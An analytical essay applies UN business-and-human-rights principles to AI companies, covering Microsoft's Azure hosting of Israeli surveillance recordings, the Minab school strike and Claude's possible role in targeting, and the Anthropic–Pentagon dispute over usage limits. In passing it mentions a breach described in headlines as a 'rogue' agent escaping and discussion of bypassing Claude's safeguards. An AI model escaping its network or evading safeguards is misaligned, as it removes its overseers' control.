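- **The state's duty to protect.** A state must protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through its laws, inspectors and courts. It should also promote respect for rights among the companies it buys from.
- **The company's responsibility to respect.** A company should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm it is involved in.
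- **Access to remedy.** People whose rights a company has harmed need a way to put things right, through a court, a regulator or a complaints procedure. A remedy can be compensation, an apology or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again.

A company has a responsibility to respect human rights even where local law does not require it or the government itself commits the abuses. Doing good elsewhere does not remove that responsibility. A developer whose model helps find a new drug would still have to answer for selling a surveillance tool to a police state.

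To meet this responsibility, a company carries out human rights due diligence. It works out whom its business could harm, acts on what it finds, checks whether that worked and tells the public what it did. AI developers already do something similar when they test models for dangerous capabilities. Unlike ordinary corporate risk management, which covers threats to the company, human rights due diligence covers threats to other people, including those who never signed a contract or opened an account with the company.

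What a company must do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The examples below are invented.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing: its own conduct brings about the harm | A developer uses its model to screen job applicants and rejects people because of their ethnicity | Stop, prevent a repeat and provide a remedy |
| Contributing: it helps or encourages someone else to do harm, or adds to harm that others are also doing | A developer adapts a model for a police force that it knows is hunting dissidents | Stop its own part, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm and help provide a remedy |
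| Directly linked: a customer or supplier does harm through the company's product, and the company did not contribute | A ministry hides illegal surveillance recordings in an ordinary cloud account | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. It need not provide the remedy itself |

Leverage means the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. A cloud provider has much more leverage over a customer that would need months to move its data than over one that can switch in an afternoon.

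Companies argue about the line between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it, because a contributor may have to pay the victims. The UN human rights office looks at how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how good its precautions were. A company can therefore become a contributor by doing nothing. A provider that learns in March that a customer is storing illegal recordings, and still renews the contract in December, has probably begun to contribute.

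### Severity and war

No company can deal with every harm at once, so the principles put the most severe ones first. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and whether it can be undone. Suppose a billing error overcharges a million users by $5 each, and a false entry in a military database kills a family of four. The billing error affects far more people, but the company can refund them. The database error should come first because the deaths are far graver and can't be reversed.

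Under the UN office's guidance, a company should not give lower priority to a possible killing just because it is unlikely. Probability therefore counts for less than it would with an insurer, who multiplies the chance of a loss by its size.

In armed conflict, mistakes are often fatal and victims can rarely reach a court. The government that should protect people may be the one attacking them, or may have lost control of the area. A company's product can also change the conflict by giving one side an advantage. In 2020 the UN's working group on business and human rights therefore called for "heightened" due diligence. A company should study who is fighting and how each side might use its product, repeat the check as the war changes, and plan in advance how it would leave. It should also respect the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets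 and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Managers who knowingly help commit a war crime can face prosecution.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Israel's military had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that intercepts communications, had collected the calls from across Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the archive was in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

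In May 2025, after an earlier review of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it hired an outside law firm to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity.

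Under the Guiding Principles, the analysis starts with the harm to the people who were recorded. Its scope was very wide, because the unit was collecting the calls of much of a population. The loss of privacy is serious and only partly reversible, since deleting a recording doesn't erase what an officer has learned from it. If the calls did guide air strikes, the harm also included deaths.

Microsoft was at least directly linked to this harm, because the unit used its product. Whether Microsoft contributed to the harm depends on what its staff knew. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021 to discuss moving intelligence material to the cloud. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. But a military unit whose job is to intercept calls is an unusual cloud customer, and heightened due diligence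 would have included asking what the data was. From August 2025 Microsoft could no longer claim not to know, so continuing unchanged would have made it a contributor.

Microsoft used its strongest leverage when it cut off the services. But the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and The Guardian's sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The surveillance therefore probably continued without Microsoft.

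In its September announcement, Microsoft offered nothing to the people on the recordings. Under the principles, it should have helped to provide a remedy if it had contributed to the harm, but did not have to if it was only linked to it. No outside body has ruled on which it was. Microsoft's own review had also missed the problem, which journalists later found. Its investigators relied on business records such as emails and contracts, because the company would not read a customer's files. That protects every customer's privacy, but it means a company has to ask most of its questions before a customer starts using its services.

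### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), published by Crust News, a site fiercely critical of the Trump administration.

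Outdated targeting data is fairly well established as the main cause of the strike on the school. The building had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the compound, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, still had the building coded as military when it passed the target to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The article cites people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry.

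Senator Schiff's office (2026) released a letter in July citing press reports that, by 2019, an analyst had noticed the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence behind the strike on the Minab school as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, had said by June that nobody did it "on purpose". But an attack can be unlawful even if nobody meant to kill children. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike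 on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that the failure was so obvious that those who chose the targets could hardly deny at least accepting the risk.

Any part Claude played is much harder to establish. Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Claude ran inside Maven, and according to The Next Web (2026) the Pentagon used the platform to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments,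 target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

All of this concerns the campaign as a whole. As the Asser Institute notes, the New York Times reported that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. That is hard to reconcile with "target identification", unless Claude was analysing targets that people had already chosen.

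The Pentagon's report could settle the question. Investigators submitted their findings in April, and a US official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed more study, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. In October the Pentagon planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections, as Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported. According to Crust News, Bloomberg learned that the report blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. This is the best evidence that some AI system mattered, but it is a second-hand account of an unpublished document and does not identify Claude.

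Amodei does not know either. In a Bloomberg interview in June, he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic lacked the access to see exactly how the military had used its models. He nonetheless said the use had stayed within Anthropic's policies because "a human makes the final decision". Amnesty International USA reports that he took this position whether or not the military had used Claude in the strike.

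Under the Guiding Principles, the United States caused the harm, and it also had binding duties under the law of war. It therefore owes the families a remedy. Amnesty International UK calls for a public investigation that covers any use of AI at each step, prosecutions where the evidence supports them, and full reparation.

Anthropic's position depends on the missing facts. If Claude had no part in selecting, checking or planning this strike, Anthropic was not linked to these deaths, though it still had to consider what Claude might do in later strikes. If Claude processed the false entry and passed it on, Anthropic was directly linked. Calling it a contributor would also require evidence that it helped make such an error likely, for example by encouraging officers to rely on Claude's summaries despite knowing that the underlying data was unreliable.

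Amodei's answer addresses only whether the military broke Anthropic's rules. A customer can obey every rule and still do terrible harm with the product, so the rules may be too weak. Human approval is poor protection against a false record, because an officer who sees the label "naval compound" is as likely as a model to get the target wrong. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of the 1,000 targets had outdated labels, people could approve every strike and still hit ten wrong buildings.

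Anthropic's lack of access is a fair excuse for not knowing the answer in June, but a weaker one for agreeing to supply a targeting system without a way to find out. Before selling to armed forces at war, a company could ask for a report on any strike that kills civilians, or require that someone check target data against recent images. The armed forces might refuse, and the company would then have to decide whether to sell. Information about the school had been online for years, so a model comparing the database with public web pages might have caught the mistake that several human reviews missed.

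### Rights that concentration can weaken

Most of the harm AI companies can do to rights is slower and harder to see than an air strike. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, published in September 2026, examines how a few companies' control of chips, cloud services and models could weaken particular rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. EU rules on privacy, competition and AI apply parts of it to private companies, but the Charter does not make every company decision grounds for a legal claim.

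| Right in the Charter | How concentration can weaken it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of science | Researchers cannot afford enough compute to check a company's claims | Universities rely on cloud credits from the firms they would be studying |
| Fair working conditions and consultation | A few suppliers shape how employers measure and manage staff, with software the employer may be unable to inspect | Spain makes companies tell workers' representatives the rules behind such algorithms |
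| Access to essential services | Large data centres compete with other users for electricity | Shortages of grid capacity have delayed housing in parts of London |
| Environmental protection | Residents bear the local costs of a worldwide service | A court in Chile ordered a review of a data centre to take account of climate change |
| Effective remedy | Responsibility is split among the developer, the cloud provider and the employer | A rejected job applicant cannot find out who made the decision |

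The study places the greatest risk where a service is important to people's lives, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. It does not treat size as a violation in itself. Someone who loses access to one chatbot can usually switch to another, but all four conditions hold for a job applicant when every large employer screens with the same secret model.

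The study draws these mechanisms from existing research and does not estimate how many people have lost anything because of them. The electricity example is the least convincing, because twenty medium-sized companies building the same data centres would use just as much power. The study argues, however, that a few very large buyers can influence how a whole grid develops while playing one region off against another. Its proposed remedies include public computing for independent researchers, contracts that let a hospital or ministry change supplier, and wider use of the rights assessments that the EU AI Act already requires before some high-risk uses.

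*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that the way leading developers talk about risk leaves out the people AI is already harming. Companies sort risks by what a model can do, then look for "safeguards" and "mitigations". This makes risk look like a property of the model that engineers can fix, and leaves little room to ask whom a company has harmed and what it owes them. The paper's main examples are the June order against Anthropic's models and the Hugging Face breach. Public discussion of the order centred on how easily someone could bypass Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic responded with a scale for rating ways to bypass them. After the breach, headlines described a "rogue" agent. An outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's governance, although it listed several human design choices that had led to the breach.

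The criticism of language has some force, since "the model escaped" is easier for a company to publish than "our staff left the network open". It is less clear that a human rights approach would move attention from future catastrophes to present harm, as Domino and Weedon want. The Guiding Principles cover possible as well as actual harm, and an engineered pandemic would rank at the top for scale, scope and irreversibility. The approach would, however, change how less severe harms are treated. The victim of a wrongful arrest or a stolen medical record is still entitled to a remedy, even though the harm falls far short of California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

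### Weak law, weak leverage and conflicting rights

The most obvious weakness of the Guiding Principles is that they are not binding law. Microsoft would have breached them if it had changed nothing after the August 2025 report, but no court could have fined it for that breach alone. Companies can also adopt the language of the Principles at little expense, by publishing a human rights policy and hiring someone to maintain it.

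Supporters reply that the principles have gradually become part of stronger rules. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, built them into its guidelines for multinational companies in 2011. Each participating government, including the American one, must run an office where anyone can complain about a breach. These offices can mediate and publish findings but cannot order compensation.

Some countries have made the checks compulsory. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses. People harmed because a company neglected this duty can sue. Germany and Norway have passed similar laws. The EU adopted a directive in 2024, but in December 2025 its lawmakers agreed to limit it to very large companies, delay it until July 2029 and leave victims' right to sue to national law.

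Compulsory checks would answer the objection, but legislators wrote these laws with clothing factories and mines in mind, so the checks mainly cover a company's suppliers. The EU directive covers a product's distribution, transport and storage but not what a customer does with it. A cloud company would have to check whether its servers contained minerals from a war zone, but not whether an army was using them to pick targets. A law meant for AI would have to cover customers' use, at least when the customers are armed forces, police or intelligence agencies.

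A harder problem is that one company's refusal may achieve little. If Amazon will host what Microsoft refuses, Microsoft loses money and the people under surveillance gain little. The simplest reply is that a company answers for its own conduct, just as a locksmith is right to refuse to help a burglar even if another locksmith agrees. Refusal also forces the customer to spend time moving and shows the next supplier what it is being asked to join. Refusal is more powerful when the industry is concentrated, although that concentration also endangers some rights. An army that needs a frontier model has only a handful of companies to ask, and if they all refuse, it will have to use a weaker model. But open-weight models are only months behind, and their developers cannot refuse access to anyone who wants to use them.

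Leaving can also make matters worse if the next supplier asks no questions. The principles allow a company to stay when the relationship is crucial or its departure would do more harm, provided it keeps trying to reduce the abuse and accepts the consequences of remaining. This exception is sensible, but a company could also use it as an excuse to keep a profitable contract. A rule that applied to every supplier would help more than one company's refusal, for the same reason that a binding pause works better than a voluntary one.

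Rights can also conflict. An army may argue that recording calls prevents attacks and so protects the right to life. OpenAI faced a smaller conflict of this kind before the Tumbler Ridge killings, when it had to weigh a user's privacy against the safety of strangers. Human rights law has a test for many of these cases. A restriction on privacy or speech must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Recording one suspect's calls under a warrant could pass this test, but recording a whole population's calls almost certainly could not, because the great majority of those people threaten nobody.

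The proportionality test is less helpful when the danger is vast and uncertain. Suppose a government wants to read everyone's conversations with a chatbot because one user in a hundred million might be designing a virus. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether that is proportionate, and a company's lawyers are badly placed to decide. A court is better suited, provided the people affected can bring a case.

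Minab shows that binding law may not be enough by itself. The United States already had a legal duty to check its targets, but American law bars most claims against the government over combat, so the families depend on officials choosing to investigate, publish the findings and pay compensation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has voted to limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until he releases the report, according to Amnesty International USA. Requiring AI suppliers to keep and disclose records of how armed forces used their models would give investigators a second source of evidence. For classified systems, the government would have to agree to this requirement before the company handed over the model.

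## Who decides how armed forces may use a private model

In the winter before the Iran war, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, negotiated over how the armed forces could use Claude. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two usage limits, which are restrictions a company places on what customers can use its model for. It would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack.

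### From contract to blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, based largely on emails and memos that the two sides filed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, on looser terms than the public gets. They could, for example, use it to analyse foreign intelligence or conduct offensive cyber operations, but the two limits always applied. The department did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

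That autumn the department discussed putting Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

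On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

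The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The war on Iran began on February 28, while the military was still using Claude. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following day Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

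### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge their use in different courts. The older one, which Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report on attacks on military networks, covers national security systems. Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires all challenges to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

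| Date in 2026 | Court | What it decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Lin | Blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law while the case went on | Whether these acts were unlawful |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on | Whether that designation was lawful |
| August 27 | Lin | Found all three acts she had blocked in March unlawful | The designation under the 2018 law |
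| September 25 | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law | The older law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |

The April order mainly decided who should bear the risk of waiting. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They left the designation in place anyway, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

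Lin's August ruling depended on why the government had acted. To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

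The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Its best evidence is Hegseth's ultimatum, which tied the designation to a contract term and did not mention the press. Lin answered that the limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and that government lawyers now described a danger that signing the contract would not remove, because Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. This shows that the government's reasons kept changing, but it does not settle what would happen to a company that refused quietly, because the First Amendment protects a company's speech more clearly than its refusal to sell.

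Lin also ruled that the older law did not fit the facts. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which she took to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures first, and nothing in the record showed that he had. Anthropic had a right to hear the accusations and answer them before the government acted. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

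The 2018 law has broader wording, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Neither word requires bad intent, so the majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that forbids some uses of its model is a risk because it controls how the model works and declines to allow those uses.

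This reading covers a lot of ordinary business, such as a software firm refusing to allow a 501st user on a license for 500. The defense secretary would still have to find a risk to national security, but the court deferred heavily to him on that. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, agrees with her. So does Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, who objects to the majority's reliance on a dictionary. The dissent fits the law's purpose better, because a buyer can read and reject a contract term but needs special powers against deception it can't see.

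### Where the cases stand

The August and September rulings can both be in force because they concern different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of products that contractors build for it. But agencies may not carry out Trump's ban, and the department may not bar its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. After Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*), which was true under the 2018 law.

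The rulings conflict on the Constitution. Lin found that the designation punished Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits in making a parallel designation the same day. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but the disagreement between the courts makes further review more likely.

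No ruling kept Claude in military use, and Lin never required the department to buy it. Michael said in June that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer gave September 30 as the target for finishing. The department has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products, including in Maven, the targeting system it used in Iran.

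### Refusing to sell, refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

Anthropic refused to sell Claude for two purposes, and the department refused to buy it on those terms. Trump and Hegseth then tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. Much of the public argument treated these three acts as one, although someone could easily approve of the first two and object to the third.

Both sides concede more than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei offered to help the department leave. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief for the department and criticised Lin's ruling. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he grants that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business".

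A measure may be a punishment if it does more than protect the buyer from terms it dislikes. Suppose a company makes boots for the army and uses Claude to run its payroll. The department can free itself from Anthropic's limits by cancelling its own Claude contract. Forcing the bootmaker to change its payroll software as well would only take a customer away from Anthropic, without protecting any soldiers. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order.

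Trump's government-wide ban is harder to classify, because an agency is normally free to stop buying Anthropic's model if it finds a better one or objects to the company's terms. But Trump ordered every agency to stop at once, including a housing regulator with no military role, while attacking the company's politics. Lin reasonably treated the ban as a penalty carried out through purchasing decisions.

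The designation under the 2018 law falls between the two. The department has a good reason to keep a restricted model out of a contractor's targeting software as well as its own, since the restriction would affect troops either way. But it could have written that requirement into the software contract. A formal finding that a company endangers national security also frightens customers the law does not cover. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns in March. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested after the September ruling that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they all stood.

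### The argument for the state

The department argues that a supplier should accept every lawful use or stay out of the business. Its reasons are that voters choose the people who command the armed forces, the law already restricts what those forces may do, and a supplier that adds its own restrictions could fail troops in combat.

Anthropic agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, as Amodei wrote. But authority over soldiers does not include authority over every supplier's terms, and the department had accepted these terms for two years. Congress, which is also part of the elected government, has the constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, and it has not voted on either of the disputed uses. The demand for "any lawful use" came from a memo by an appointed official.

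Existing law limits military use of AI less than is sometimes claimed. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive. On surveillance, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches, yet federal agencies have bought Americans' phone location records from data brokers without a warrant.

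In secret programmes, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency monitored some Americans' international calls without the warrants that a 1978 law seemed to require. Justice Department lawyers had approved the programme, and the public learned of it only in 2005. A supplier bound to permit all lawful uses would have had little ground to object.

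The concern about troops in combat deserves more weight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Vague terms can also make officers hesitate, because they may not know how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass".

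If hundreds of drones approached a base whose crew had a few seconds to deal with each one, and Claude controlled the only guns fast enough to respond, a ban on autonomous fire would be deadly. This is a good reason to write exceptions into a contract in advance, even though navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles since about 1980 and a general-purpose language model would be a poor replacement for them.

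Michael told the court in March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the questions, change the model or switch it off. Its limits on the department's use were therefore written terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Nobody can rule that out by inspecting a model's weights, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". But the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models. The department tests each new version before installing it, and an audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found no evidence of tampering. The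 National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly used Mythos from April, and that is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

### The argument for the company

Anthropic argued that a model's maker knows best where the model is unreliable. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The maker does have an advantage, since it has trained the model and studied its failures, but it knows much less about the battlefield. It may also not know how often the human gunner or older machine that Claude would replace makes mistakes.

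A limit based on reliability should therefore come with a test for lifting it. If Claude met an agreed standard in trials that the department and Anthropic designed together, this reason for the limit would no longer apply. Anthropic said it had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable. But its published terms included no standard, so the department could reasonably worry that Anthropic would never judge the model ready.

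The limit on surveillance rests on a different claim, that AI has changed what a government can do under existing law. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency legally buys a week of location records for 300 million phones, and an analyst needs an hour to work out where one person went and whom they met. Covering everyone would take 300 million hours, or a year's work for 150,000 analysts. If a model could do it for 10 cents a person, the total would be $30 million. The law would be the same in both cases, but the cost of labour used to limit how many people a government could track.

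This is a strong argument for updating the law, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic do it, because Anthropic's terms bind only its own customers and nobody elected the people who wrote them. However, Anthropic only declined to supply one tool for surveillance, which any company may do unless a law requires otherwise. It did not claim the power to stop the department from surveilling anyone.

A company's freedom to refuse military work is easiest to defend when the military has other suppliers. A bakery can refuse an army contract because there are other bakeries. If only one company could build a model that detected incoming missiles, its refusal would leave the country exposed, and most people would want the government to be able to compel it. Hegseth weakened any such case for compelling Anthropic when he told Amodei that he "had many other vendors to choose from".

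### When a supplier withdraws during a war

In September 2022 Elon Musk declined an emergency request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea, where Ukraine was planning to attack Russian warships. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Ukrainian forces depended on Starlink and had nothing comparable, so a private individual decided whether the operation could go ahead. The department worries about this kind of private power.

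Musk could do this because SpaceX runs the satellites. Anthropic could not cut off access in the same way, because it had given the military a copy of a model that worked without the company's involvement. It could have refused to supply newer versions or send engineers, which would have hurt over months but not in the middle of a battle. A supplier's power in wartime therefore depends heavily on where its product runs, and a buyer can settle that before signing the contract.

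A supplier that lets an army rely on its product takes on some responsibility for what happens if it withdraws. The contract could forbid a sudden shutdown and require several months of service after either side ends the deal. Anthropic could have accepted this and kept both limits. The main drawback is that a company might learn that its model is being used for plainly unlawful killing and still owe months of service. It would need a right to suspend that use quickly, probably with an independent judge or inspector to decide whether the accusation was sound.

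The department's conduct also shows that armed forces can cope with losing a supplier in wartime. It chose to remove Claude during a war, though it gave itself 180 days to do so, which is very different from losing a service overnight. Still, it is hard for the department to argue that troops could not manage without a model while ordering its removal.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. But it accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. After criticism, including that the deal was opportunistic, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the two sides added stronger language on surveillance.

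| Term | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's agreement, as amended in March |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses that Anthropic's policy permits | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data, consistent with applicable law |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
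| Where the model runs | On systems Anthropic cannot reach | In the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, the safety software and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is clearly weaker. It applies only where another rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the department can't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. That protection is useful, but the limit adds little to the present rules.

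The surveillance clause is closer to what Anthropic wanted, and it addresses the largest gap in the law by naming bought data. But the words "intentional" and "consistent with applicable law" leave room for dispute. An agency could say it was watching foreigners and picked up Americans' messages by accident. Much of the existing collection of Americans' communications happens this way.

OpenAI's means of enforcement look stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's screening software can block a request before the model answers, whereas Anthropic could only have complained about a breach after the fact, and only if it found out. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the screening does have a real limitation. If a request contains a list of locations and an instruction to find patterns, a filter can't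 determine whether the people are Americans, how the agency got the data or whether a million similar lists will follow. Cleared staff could ask about these things if the department let them see enough.

If the safety software works, OpenAI has more practical power over military operations than Anthropic had, because OpenAI runs the service and can refuse individual requests. The department accepted this arrangement but called Anthropic a danger for supposedly having the same ability. This suggests that the department objected less to a supplier's technical control than to a supplier's claim to decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

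### Did the refusal change anything?

Anyone who thinks refusal is pointless can cite the OpenAI deal. The department kept access to frontier AI, and Anthropic lost its influence over how the military used it. Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok were also available on GenAI.mil or due to be added. Similarly, after 2001 the telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to hand over customers' call records because its lawyers doubted the request was legal, and the government collected records from other companies.

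But a substitute supplier does not always offer the same terms. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days, under public pressure that would probably not have existed if Anthropic had signed quietly. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and companies competing for a small number of researchers have to care what they think. The refusal seems to have won some protection on surveillance and very little on weapons. It also hurt Anthropic enough to discourage the next company from refusing, particularly a smaller one that could not afford two lawsuits.

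The day after the deal, Altman answered questions on the social network X and raised the broader question of whether a democratically elected government or unelected private companies should have more power. He favoured the government and was surprised that people disagreed. The question is easy to answer in this general form, since few people want chief executives to run wars. It becomes more pressing as the number of suppliers falls. If only three companies could build a model the military needed and all three banned the same use, they would in effect have set national policy.

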